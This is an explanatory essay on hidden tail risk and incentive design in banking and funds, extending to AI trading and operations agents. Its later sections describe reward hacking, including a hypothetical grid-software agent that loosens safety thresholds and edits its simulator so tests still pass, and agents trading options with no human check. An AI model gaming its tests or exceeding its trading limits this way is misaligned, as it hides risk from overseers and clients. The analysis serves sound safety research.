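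Hoffmann and colleagues would therefore raise capital requirements first and use deferral only as a supplement. Their argument is strong for a bank whose owners understand its risks and like them. It fits UBS less well, because the board didn't want much more risk and had failed to see how much the bank already had. At a bank like that, deferral could still have helped by giving traders a reason to ask questions.

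Some evidence suggests that banks adjust other parts of pay in response to deferral rules. *Does the bonus cap work?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, summarises a study of six large British banks that found some signs that the rules had raised bankers' total pay.

### What happened when the rules changed

Britain's 2010 Remuneration Code required banks to defer a large part of bonuses for at least three years. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared British banks with other British companies before and after the code. Systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads from one firm to the financial system or from the system to the firm, rose for both groups after 2010 but rose less for the banks, as the regulators had intended. More of the banks' chief executives also left voluntarily.

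An earlier version of the study covered 2,470 executives at 532 companies from 2006 to 2012, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* (2016). Shares in the affected financial firms rose 5% in the three days around the code's announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected it to do much harm.

The difference in risk is hard to attribute to the code, though. Banks were recovering from a crisis that had hit them harder than other companies, and regulators were tightening many other rules at the time. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect disappears when the comparison is with banks in the EU or the United States. The EU comparison may understate the code's effect, because EU banks were getting similar pay rules, so the US comparison is stronger evidence against an effect.

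De Angelis and colleagues studied a change in the opposite direction, Britain's removal of its bonus cap in October 2023. They compared British banks with EU banks, which still had a cap. Total pay for top managers rose by about 19% relative to the EU banks, as a 32% rise in bonuses and other variable pay outweighed a 15% fall in fixed pay. Yet they found little sign of an immediate rise in tail risk, measured by value at risk, expected shortfall or the price of insurance against the banks' default. That price may have started to rise slowly in early 2025.

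British banks did borrow more, and their shares became more sensitive to the overall market, by 15% to 22% of the average. Managers seem to have responded to the change by taking more ordinary, visible risk. The tail-risk result is much less reassuring than it sounds, because two years without a banking crash would look much the same whether or not the banks had taken on hidden tail risk. The study also tests only the effect of bonus size, because British banks still had to defer bonuses.

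De Angelis and colleagues cite Kolasinski and Yang (2018), who found that American financial firms had more subprime exposure and a higher risk of distress when their chief executives could sell shares and options sooner. They also cite Bennett and colleagues (2021), who found more tail risk at banks that tied pay more closely to short-term results. Both findings fit the case for longer deferral, but boards that are comfortable with risk may also be less likely to insist on long vesting periods.

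Even less direct evidence supports clawbacks. Companies that adopted them voluntarily seem to have taken somewhat less risk afterwards, but their boards may already have been growing more cautious. To study the SEC's compulsory rule, researchers compared newly covered companies with those that already had a clawback. University of Colorado's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025) reports that in data from 2019 to 2024, chief executives' pay did not rise and companies did not move away from performance pay. Companies invested in better financial reporting instead, according to the University at Buffalo (2025). That is a sensible response to a rule about accounting errors, but it has little bearing on losses that a company reports correctly.

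### Malus in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of several rules changing at once, because the researcher decides who gets which contract. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) found that people took more risk when their bonus rose with gains but did not fall with losses. A bonus cap or malus made them more careful. This effect weakened, and sometimes disappeared, when people had to reach a high target to get any bonus at all. This makes sense because someone who gets no bonus below the target has little reason to care how far she misses it by.

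In a later experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane tied bonuses to how well people did compared with their peers. This increased risk-taking and greatly weakened the effect of both malus and the cap. That is worrying for finance because investors and employers routinely rank managers against each other. People took less risk when they could get a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

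Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, warn that a cap could also discourage people from searching for good projects, which might leave banks with riskier ones. The laboratory experiments can't reproduce a position that looks safe for six years and then fails, so they are better evidence of people's appetite for risk than of their willingness to hide it.

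### Mutual-fund managers with longer evaluation windows

The most encouraging evidence for longer evaluation windows comes from mutual funds. Since 2005, American funds have had to disclose how they pay their managers. *Portfolio manager compensation and mutual fund performance* (Ma, Tang and Gomez, 2016) uses hand-collected disclosures from more than 3,400 funds between 2006 and 2011. About 79% of the funds explicitly tied bonuses to investment performance, measured over windows that ranged from three months to ten years and averaged three years.

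Among diversified US stock funds, an evaluation window 1.2 years longer was associated with about 0.28 percentage points more alpha a year. Across all types of fund, the figure was 0.36 points. Investors received nearly all of this after fees. Managers with longer windows also changed their funds' risk less during the year. The relationship held for both long-tenured and short-tenured managers, so it doesn't simply reflect good managers staying longer and getting longer windows.

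These differences are meaningful because many managers struggle to beat an index. The sample period includes 2008, so at least one crash could show up in the results. But the windows were not randomly assigned, and a patient, well-run company might choose long windows and also invest well for other reasons. Most of these funds also hold ordinary shares and bonds, which leaves their managers less room to hide tail risk than hedge fund managers have. Ma and colleagues note that a very long window could have a drawback, because it protects a manager who has stopped trying.

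### Seeing the positions

An investor who can see what a fund holds does not need decades of returns to detect its tail risk. Anyone who saw the positions of Lo's imaginary fund would have known that a large fall in the market could ruin it.

Hedge funds resist disclosing their positions because rivals can copy a good strategy, or trade against a fund that they know will soon have to sell. A fund can limit this risk by showing its positions to an independent firm that passes only the risk figures on to investors. Managers can also get around disclosure by changing their holdings just before the reporting date and changing them back afterwards. The quarterly lists that American regulators have long required from large managers leave out options the manager has sold, so a put seller's main risk would not appear there. A manager can also imitate a put by trading ordinary shares, as Capital Decimation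 Partners II did.

Inspection also depends on the source of the data. Structured Alpha's investors received detailed risk reports, but the managers had altered them. Data that come straight from the broker or the bank that holds the assets are much harder to fake.

Stress tests require staff who can value complicated contracts. A manager who knows the scenario can also design her portfolio around it. If investors test only for a 20% fall in the market, she can sell puts with strike prices 25% below its current level. If the market is down 20% when the puts expire, the fund owes nothing on them, but a 40% fall could wipe it out. Structured Alpha's managers did something similar when they bought just enough cheap puts to pass their firm's test. Testers can make this harder by trying a wide range of falls and changing the scenarios without notice.

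### Loss limits and capital charges

LJM's owner overruled a correct warning from its stress tests, so someone also needs the power to cut a position. A hard limit restricts the position in advance. If Lo's fund had been allowed to lose at most 10% of its capital in a 20% market fall, it could have sold puts on about 25,000 units of the index instead of 265,000, and would have earned about 0.4% over the two months instead of 4%. The limit removes most of the profit along with most of the danger. Its main drawback is that it also restricts sellers whose premiums are high enough to justify the risk.

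Theory gives some support to restricting what a manager may hold. In *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter find that if a manager can credibly report what she has learned about the market, the best contract sets her pay and also limits which portfolios she may choose.

A stop-loss order, which closes a position after it has lost a set amount, is a weaker safeguard. It helps in a slow decline, but not when a strategy loses 60% at once, as the losing one in the running example does. It might not have saved Dynamic Alpha either, since the fund would have had to trade when the gap between buying and selling prices was enormous. Buying protection beforehand is safer. A fund that sells a put at 380 and buys one at 350 can lose at most $30 a unit, less any premium left after paying for the second put. This works as long as the seller of the protection can pay, which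 was the problem with UBS's bond insurers.

Traders can evade a limit by choosing risks it doesn't measure. UBS's super senior tranches barely registered in its value at risk, so a limit on value at risk didn't constrain them. Traders can also divide a position between several desks, each within its own limit, so somebody has to add up the whole firm's exposure.

Capital charges change the incentives of the bank's owners. In the earlier example, shareholders with $5 in the bank gained from a losing bet because others bore most of the possible $25 loss. If shareholders had to put up $25, they would bear all of it, and the bet would cost them 30 cents on average. They would oppose the bet once their stake passed $19. Hoffmann and colleagues prefer capital rules because owners with more to lose will want contracts that discourage the bet.

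The objection to requiring more equity is that banks regard it as more expensive than debt, so they may lend less or charge borrowers more. They can also look for assets with low capital charges. A charge based on credit ratings, for example, would have been small for UBS's AAA-rated tranches. A bank can impose a similar charge internally by making each desk pay a realistic rate for its funding. UBS's super senior business had such a thin margin that a slightly higher internal interest rate would have made it unprofitable.

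### Managers' own money

Taleb and Sandis argue that anyone whose decisions could harm others should be exposed to some of the harm. They call this skin in the game, and they want it as a general rule because outsiders often can't measure tail risk. They trace the idea back to Hammurabi's code, under which a builder could be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner.

A modest stake in the fund can be enough to deter a manager who knows the odds from gaming. In the running example, the losing strategy earns its manager about $0.32 million a year more in expected incentive fees than the sound one, but the fund does almost $5 million worse. If she owns 6% of the fund, her share of that shortfall roughly cancels the extra fees, and with a larger stake she would do better with the sound strategy.

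Foster and Young's imitator is harder to deter because he bets at fair odds, so his own stake neither gains nor loses on average. They show that his expected wealth remains the same fraction of a skilled manager's when he owns part of the fund (74% in the ten-year example). He can also cancel the risk on his stake by trading options in a private account. Investors can forbid this, but they would have to see his personal accounts to enforce it.

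Rules that require managers to invest their own money keep out talented people who aren't rich. They can also make the managers who qualify too cautious, since a manager with most of her savings in one fund has more to fear from a loss than her investors do. And they don't reliably prevent sincere mistakes. Dynamic Alpha's managers had a significant amount of their own money in the fund. A stake gives a manager a reason to check her assumptions, but it doesn't ensure that she finds the mistake.

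### Paying people to look for rare dangers

Every remedy that depends on positions needs someone to examine those positions, and that person's work is also hard to judge. Noe and Young compare a bank's risk manager with a scientist who has a 1% chance of making a valuable invention if she works hard and no chance otherwise. The extra work costs her the equivalent of £10,000. A firm can motivate her by offering a £1 million bonus for the invention, which has an expected cost of £10,000 because the firm will pay it only one time in a hundred.

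Now suppose the risk manager can prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen with a probability of 1%, and that the effort again costs him £10,000. The bank can't tell whether he is working, so it pays him a bonus if no disaster occurs. Working raises his chance of the bonus from 99% to 100%, so the bonus has to be £1 million to justify the effort, but this time the bank always pays it. Rewarding his effort costs the bank a hundred times as much, because a lazy risk manager nearly always gets the same result as a careful one.

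Armies handle the problem by punishing sentries who fall asleep, which works because an officer can see that a sentry is asleep. An officer of a bank would find it much harder to tell whether an analyst is looking for danger or only appearing to. Noe and Young conclude that finance should rely more on ethical values, such as a duty of care to customers and shareholders. That might well help, but an investor can't easily check for such values when hiring. A more practical option is to test the analysts by adding a position with a known hidden danger to the data and seeing whether anyone reports it. The bank then learns something about their work within days, at least for the kinds of danger it knows how to fake.

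## How the same pattern could arise in AI agents

Regulators designed deferral and clawback for people motivated by pay. AI agents aren't paid, but the same problem could arise with them. Developers train agents to get high scores and then choose among them by test results, and both the scores and the tests usually cover a limited period.

### Rewards, episodes and tests

Many AI agents that trade or run operations use a language model to choose actions, such as placing an order or changing a database. Developers often improve these agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and the training software adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt, from its start until the scoring stops, is called an episode, which for a trading agent might be a simulated year.

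*MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) describes an agent that has sold options on the S&P 500 and must decide at each step whether to hold the position or close it. Training looks for the way of deciding that gives the highest expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + ... + *γ*^*T* *r*_*T*.

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *T* is the last step of the episode, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.99 per trading day, a loss 500 days away counts for less than 1% of its size. The sum leaves out any loss after the episode ends, even one on the next day.

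The reward may come from human raters, another AI model acting as a judge, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these can give the same score to very different behaviour. A flawed evaluator might give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Similarly, a trading agent that picked good shares and one that sold crash insurance would earn equal rewards if both made 6%.

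Srivastava and Aryan (2025) warn in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* that rewarding an agent only for its Sharpe ratio or total return can encourage reward hacking, where the agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Goetzmann and colleagues found that the payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio involves selling puts and calls. An agent that can trade options and is trained to maximize its Sharpe ratio would probably learn to sell them, though this is an inference.

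After training, developers compare several agents on test tasks or past market data and deploy the one with the best results.

### Losses that come after the episode

Suppose an agent manages maintenance at a factory, and its reward for each 30-day episode is the money it saves. Skipping an inspection saves $10,000 but carries a 1% chance that a crack will go unnoticed and cause a $5 million breakdown at least six months later. The expected cost of skipping is $50,000, five times the saving. Yet the agent earns an extra $10,000 of reward in every episode in which it skips the inspection, and running more episodes would never show it a breakdown because each episode ends too early.

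More training helps if the loss can occur within an episode. In a simulator with the true odds, about 1,100 of 10,000 one-year episodes of the losing strategy from the running example would include a crash. The average reward would be negative, and the agent would probably learn to do something else. This is an advantage over a human manager, who experiences each year only once.

The advantage shrinks for rarer events. If a disaster occurs in one episode out of 10,000, a training run of 5,000 episodes has a 61% chance of missing it. The advantage also shrinks if the episodes all come from the same history, since replaying ten calm years a million times adds no crashes. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, note that financial crises are hard for machine learning because they are infrequent and unique. When a loss does occur, a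 single score at the end does not identify the decision that caused it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes this as a growing problem for agents that make many decisions per episode, because the effects of an early choice may appear only many steps later.

Carlsmith's *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* uses "incentivized episode" for the period that training directly pressures a model to care about, though a model might still come to care about what happens afterwards. The LessWrong post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes an AI that seeks reward only in the current episode from one that seeks it for a larger group, such as all models with the same weights. From these definitions, we can infer that an AI that cares only about the current episode has no reason to prevent a breakdown in month seven. We can also infer that an AI that wants reward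 for its copies might prevent the breakdown if it would lower their scores, but might also have a reason to hide the cause.

One way to include later losses in the reward is to simulate them. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw simulated future outcomes before they rated an AI consultant's advice. Their ratings produced more useful advice than immediate ratings did, both in simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. For the factory, the simulation would have to cover more than six months and include cracks.

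### Choosing the best of many agents

Selection can favour hidden tail risk even if training does not. Suppose a developer has many versions of a trading agent, of which 5% happen to run the losing strategy and the rest run the sound one. She tests every version over the same three years, during which no crash occurs, and deploys the one with the highest return. If returns in ordinary months are independent and normally distributed, her chance of picking a crash-prone version depends on how many versions she tests.

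| Versions tested | Crash-prone versions | Chance that the best performer is crash-prone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 29% |
| 100 | 5 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 64% |

A larger search makes the mistake more likely because the extra 0.2% a month matters most among the very best results. Firms have always been able to test many human traders, but testing a thousand versions of a program is much cheaper.

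An agent may also search for strategies itself. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, notes that an agent that keeps proposing and refining strategies can run dozens of tests before its operator sees any results. He had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 propose a hundred strategies for American shares and recorded every trial. The best of the 102 trials had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the shares in equal amounts. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the agent had not seen, the same strategy's ratio fell to 0.18. It returned 4.7% over those four years, while holding the shares returned 40.8%. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the best strategy's ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

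Others have found similar gaps. In *VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for alpha, the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios had a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71, compared with −0.23 for all 852. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trading system FinMem gained 23.26% on Microsoft shares in one test but lost 22.04% when researchers used a slightly different test period and included trading costs.

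These results show that selection inflates records, mostly through luck and neglected costs, but not that the chosen strategies had hidden tail risk. Gencay's first period even included a crash, the market fall of March 2020. The claim that selection also favours crash-prone agents is an inference from the arithmetic in the table.

The deflated Sharpe ratio helped in Gencay's main test, where the GPT-4.1 strategy scored 0.86, below the required 0.95. But it cannot detect a flaw that isn't visible in the returns. Gencay planted a strategy that improperly used the next day's prices, and it had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a perfect deflated score. Waiting for more data is slow. Gencay calculated that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new results before that ratio clearly differs from zero.

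### People who are judged over short windows

Investors, employers and customers also judge the people who build, sell and deploy an agent, often over about a year. Suppose a vendor runs the losing strategy for twelve months and uses the record to sell the agent to a fund. The fund's manager then runs it for another twelve months and collects a bonus. There is a 79% chance that no crash occurs in those two years, so both will probably have been paid before the first crash.

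Neither of them has to be dishonest. The manager may trust the vendor's tests much as UBS's managers trusted the bank's risk controls, and she may understand the agent's trades less well than her own. Her contract has not changed, so she is paid the same whether a person or a program sold the puts.

This part of the argument rests on evidence about human managers. The closest direct support is *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), which advises people who fund trading agents to treat a few good months as weak evidence. In its tests, a year of results from one run was not enough to tell most models apart. The gap between the final results of two runs of the same model was more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

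Better training methods would not solve this problem by themselves. A developer who knew how to train an agent over ten simulated years might have little reason to pay for that training if customers compared products by last year's return.

### An agent that cannot lose more than its budget

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show how an agent can favour rare disasters even when its designer has asked it only to maximize expected reward. The agent has a budget, which grows with its gains and shrinks with its losses. When the budget reaches zero, the process stops. If *R* is the reward from some outcome and *b* is the remaining budget, the agent experiences only

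max(−*b*, *R*).

This is limited liability, as with a fund manager's incentive fee. Someone else bears whatever part of the loss exceeds the budget.

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the human's remaining patience. The assistant scores 10 points if the human is satisfied, 1 if neutral, −20 if dissatisfied and −100 if very dissatisfied. It has 10 points left and one more reply to give.

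| Reply | Possible outcomes | True expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

For the extreme answer, the agent calculates 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, because it can lose only the 10 points it has. It therefore picks the extreme answer, with its rare severe outcome, although the moderate answer would be better for the human. With a budget above 50, the agent would choose the moderate answer, because it would bear enough of the loss itself.

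A harsher penalty has no effect, because an agent with a budget of 10 would still count the worst outcome as −10 even if the penalty were a million points instead of 100. Within the model, the designer has to make a harmless alternative more attractive, here by adding more than 8 points to the reward for asking for more detail.

The same set-up can make an agent too cautious when many rounds remain. An action's total value to the agent is its clipped reward plus the value of future rounds, weighted by the chance of surviving to play them. If those rounds are worth *V*, the extreme answer is worth 9 + 0.95*V* and asking for more detail is worth 1 + *V*, so asking is better once *V* exceeds 160. An assistant with little patience to draw on and a long conversation ahead would keep asking harmless questions, even though the human would gain more from an answer. This simplified version ignores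 the benefit of building up a larger budget. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' full calculation, the agent stops choosing the extreme answer at between 100 and 200 rounds.

Extending the horizon is therefore one way to discourage the gamble, but it works poorly against very rare disasters. Suppose the extreme answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 points. Its true average is slightly below zero, but an agent with a budget of 10 would still choose it over asking for more detail unless the future were worth almost 9,000 points.

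The model assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities and its own budget. Real agents may be less consistent, although in the researchers' informal tests, a few reasoning models chose as the theory predicts. Clipping matters only when a loss exceeds the budget, so the losing strategy's 60% crash would count in full.

A trading simulator that closes an account at zero would create this kind of clipping. OptionSellers' clients lost their deposits and ended up owing their broker money, but such a simulator would record only the lost deposits. The obvious fix is to subtract the whole debt from the agent's reward. This is easier than making a human manager pay, because the reward is only a number in a program.

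### What the finite-evaluation result proves

Wang and Huang (2026) make a broader argument in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, the quality of an agent's work has several dimensions, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent responds to the evaluation and has limited effort to divide among the dimensions. It behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the dimensions, with diminishing returns to effort. Each weight mixes what the designer values with what the evaluation rewards.

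They prove that the agent will then put too little effort into anything the evaluation leaves out. Suppose profit and crash resistance matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The best split is 50 units on each. If the evaluation measures only profit and has an influence of one half, the agent's weight on crash resistance falls from 1 to 0.5 while its weight on profit stays at 1. The agent then spends 80 units on profit and 20 on crash resistance, and the total value of its work falls by about 5%.

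Wang and Huang's second proof concerns agents with many tools. It adds the assumption that the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, since tools can interact. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that the distortion must also grow, but their first proof does not establish this. In their model, an agent with no evaluation would divide its effort exactly as the designer wished, because the weights would contain only the designer's values.

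The paper presents two further ideas as conjectures. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent will start to weaken the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work that is hard to assess. The second is that making the agent more capable beyond that point could leave its designer worse off. Both need extra assumptions, and the proof of the first is incomplete.

"Finite" here refers to the number of things measured, not the length of time. The model has one period and no rare events. The example above applies it to tail risk by treating losses after the evaluation window as an unmeasured dimension, but that application is an inference. The result also predicts that an agent will neglect safety, which is milder than actively selling crash insurance to raise its score.

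### Why AI agents may be easier to check than managers

Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) argues that regulators' usual rewards and penalties fail with AI because it "does not care about bonuses or punishment". This is a problem for regulators who rely on clawback, but it also avoids some difficulties with human pay. A developer can withhold a training reward until the end of a simulated decade without the agent resigning or needing money in the meantime. An agent also has no private account in which to offset its exposure, unless someone gives it one.

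A firm can learn more about an agent than it could from a human trader's career, because it can run an exact copy of the agent through simulated crashes that have not happened. If it ran the losing strategy through 1,000 simulated decades with the true odds of a crash, about 700 of them would contain at least one.

The simulated crashes have to resemble real ones, though. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) trained an agent to hedge the positions of a firm that trades options with customers. On data from 2018 to 2023, the agent's expected shortfall was 3.1% lower than with delta hedging, the standard method of offsetting small price moves. The version trained on real market history also did better than versions trained in simulated markets. Reinforcement learning can reduce tail risk when developers aim for that, but the improvement was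 small and the test covered only one period.

A firm can also log every order an agent places and every instruction it receives. Comparing such logs with what investors had been told would have exposed Structured Alpha's missing hedges. But someone still has to interpret even a complete record, since an agent could disguise put selling as ordinary share trades, as Capital Decimation Partners II did.

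### Copies and a larger search

A thousand clients who deploy the same agent may all hold the same hidden exposure, whereas a thousand human managers would differ somewhat from one another. The clients would then get no warning from early failures, just as managers get none when they have all sold protection against the same market fall. If each client had $100 million in the losing strategy, a crash would cost them about $60 billion in total.

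Different models may not provide much diversification. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, whose co-authors include Andrew Lo, the creator of Capital Decimation Partners, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, then compared what was left. If these remaining trades have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average across *N* models is

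(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the paper's data, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so even an unlimited number of similar models could not reduce the variance by more than about half. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference.

Similar behaviour among AI agents can help or harm a market. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when every model received the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The experiment had one asset and did not look for hidden tail risk, so it is an inference that capable models would share the same tail exposure. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) likewise think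 AI could either stabilize the financial system or intensify its crises. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists reliance on the same few leading models among the system's main weaknesses. Shared settings can have a similar effect. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports that one combination of settings accounted for 62% of forced closures of positions.

An agent can also search far more strategies than a human manager could, including some that no inspector has thought of. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds.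 It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The utility gets fewer small outages but a greater risk of a catastrophic blackout, much as a put seller collects small premiums but risks a large loss.

An agent acting at random would be unlikely to find such a plan, so the danger in this example grows as the agent becomes more capable. Once engineers notice the plan, they can change the reward to rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe reward for a very capable agent would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They also consider clusters of similar outcomes and argue that the difficulty remains. However,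 an engineer who knows why protective thresholds exist can rule out many dangerous changes at once. The theorem therefore probably overstates the problem for familiar equipment and applies better where an agent can find new kinds of risk.

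## Evidence and safeguards for AI agents managing money and operations

Customers of several American brokers can now let an AI agent trade options for them. Robinhood opened its platform to agents in May 2026, at first only for shares, and later added options for all its US customers. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade by September. At some brokers, an agent can sell the same crash insurance as Lo's imaginary fund without anyone having to approve the order.

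### What agents may do at brokers

For *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) read the documentation of eight brokers and exchanges that offer connections for AI agents. The most dangerous permission is to sell uncovered (naked) options, as OptionSellers did, because the loss on an uncovered call has no limit.

| Broker or exchange | Who confirms an order | Can the agent sell uncovered options? | Worst possible loss |
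|---|---|---|---|
| OKX, Public, Webull | Nobody | Yes | Unlimited |
| tastytrade | The agent itself, after a trial run | Yes, if the account allows it | Unlimited |
| Interactive Brokers, TradeStation | The customer, every time | Yes, if the account allows it | Unlimited |
| Robinhood | The customer, unless she turns this off | No | Limited, but may include a large loss on shares |
| Alpaca | Nobody | No | Limited, but may include a large loss on shares |

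At tastytrade, the agent that requests the trial run can also confirm the order, so no one else has to review it. Webull's code defines limits on order value and quantity but doesn't check option orders against them. Robinhood keeps agents in a separate account with a spending limit. Its two official descriptions differ on whether agents may sell options or only buy them, and the table follows the more permissive one.

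Human approval limits how often an agent acts, but not how much a single order can lose. Suppose an agent sells a put on 100 shares with a strike price of $100, buys another with a strike of $95, and keeps $100 of premium after paying for the second put. It can lose at most $400. Without the second put, it could lose about $9,900 if the shares became worthless. The second put usually expires worthless, so an agent that stopped buying it would save money and show better results until the shares collapsed. A customer asked to approve the sale without the second put would see a routine order that brings in a premium.

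### Limits in 26 options-trading systems

Wang and Saxena scored 26 systems: the eight connections above, two academic designs and sixteen open-source projects. They gave full credit only for safeguards outside the language model, such as program code that blocks an order whatever the model decides. A rule in the prompt earned partial credit, because the model might not follow it.

| Feature | Number of systems |
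|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Can trade without a required human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach unlimited loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce some limit on orders outside the model | 10 of 22 |
| Have monitoring and an off switch outside the model | 5 of 22 |
| Calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a cap on it | 4 of 22 |
| Have full safeguards for market stress | 0 of 26 |

Limits were rarest in the systems that reach the most people. Only three of the eight broker connections and one of the seven most popular open-source projects had a limit, compared with six of the seven less popular projects that can place orders. Four of the 13 systems that can incur unlimited losses limit the size of an order, but even a single uncovered call has no maximum loss.

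The scores come from documents and code, not from live trading. A broker may have safeguards it does not document, and a customer may have switched off documented ones. Wang and Saxena also chose nine of the projects for their variety, so the totals do not describe a typical sample. Without those nine, 11 of the remaining 17 systems can reach unlimited loss. The survey covers what agents can do and does not measure how often they do it.

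### How short most tests are

Rare losses are likely to show up only in long tests, and most tests of trading agents are short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists nine earlier trading systems. Seven have a stated test period, ranging from three months for TradingAgents to two years for MarketSenseAI 2.0. FinMem and FinAgent were each tested for six months. Tests in live markets are often even shorter. DeepFund's lasted 24 trading days and LiveTradeBench's lasted 50.

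When the true Sharpe ratio is near zero, the standard error of an annual ratio measured over *T* years is about 1/√*T*, so the 95% confidence interval is about 3.9/√*T* wide. The table applies these formulas to each test length and adds the chance that a test of that length would miss the crash in the running example.

| Test length | Example | Width of the 95% interval for the annual Sharpe ratio | Chance of no crash |
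|---|---|---|---|
| 24 trading days | DeepFund | 12.7 | 99% |
| 50 trading days | LiveTradeBench | 8.8 | 98% |
| 3 months | TradingAgents | 7.8 | 97% |
| 6 months | FinMem, FinAgent | 5.5 | 94% |
| 2 years | MarketSenseAI 2.0 | 2.8 | 79% |
| 20 years | Li and colleagues | 0.9 | 9% |

Actual results agree with this formula. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a November 2026 benchmark, started from 26 leaderboard entries that each covered about a year. The median width of their Sharpe ratio intervals was 3.9, so an agent with a measured ratio of 1 could have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3. Narrowing the interval to a width of 1 would take about 15 years of data.

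### What longer tests found

Li and colleagues retested FinMem and FinAgent with the FINSABER framework, which covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market. They began with the six months in which the systems had originally looked good. The FinMem paper had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla shares, but in the new run FinMem gained 19.9% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o.

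Over the full twenty years, the advantage mostly disappeared. When the test used randomly chosen shares, holding them returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. When it used shares that had recently risen, FinAgent returned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for holding, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower. Neither system had a statistically significant alpha.

Li and colleagues also compared good and bad market years. In years when the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, the average Sharpe ratio was −0.28 for holding the shares, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. Only 2008 clearly meets that definition between 2004 and 2024, so these averages reflect a single crisis. The losses also came from owning shares in a falling market, a risk investors could see.

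The November 2026 benchmark used newer models and covered three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. Agents could buy any of 56 large American shares and made decisions once every five trading days. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any one run, because an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to stand out from chance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents as a group probably had no skill at picking shares.

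The six models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. Neither benchmark included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which were among the strongest public models in December 2026. Stronger models might be better at picking shares, but they might also be better at finding strategies with hidden tail risk, and it would be hard to distinguish the two with a test of about a year.

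### Whether agents choose tail risk

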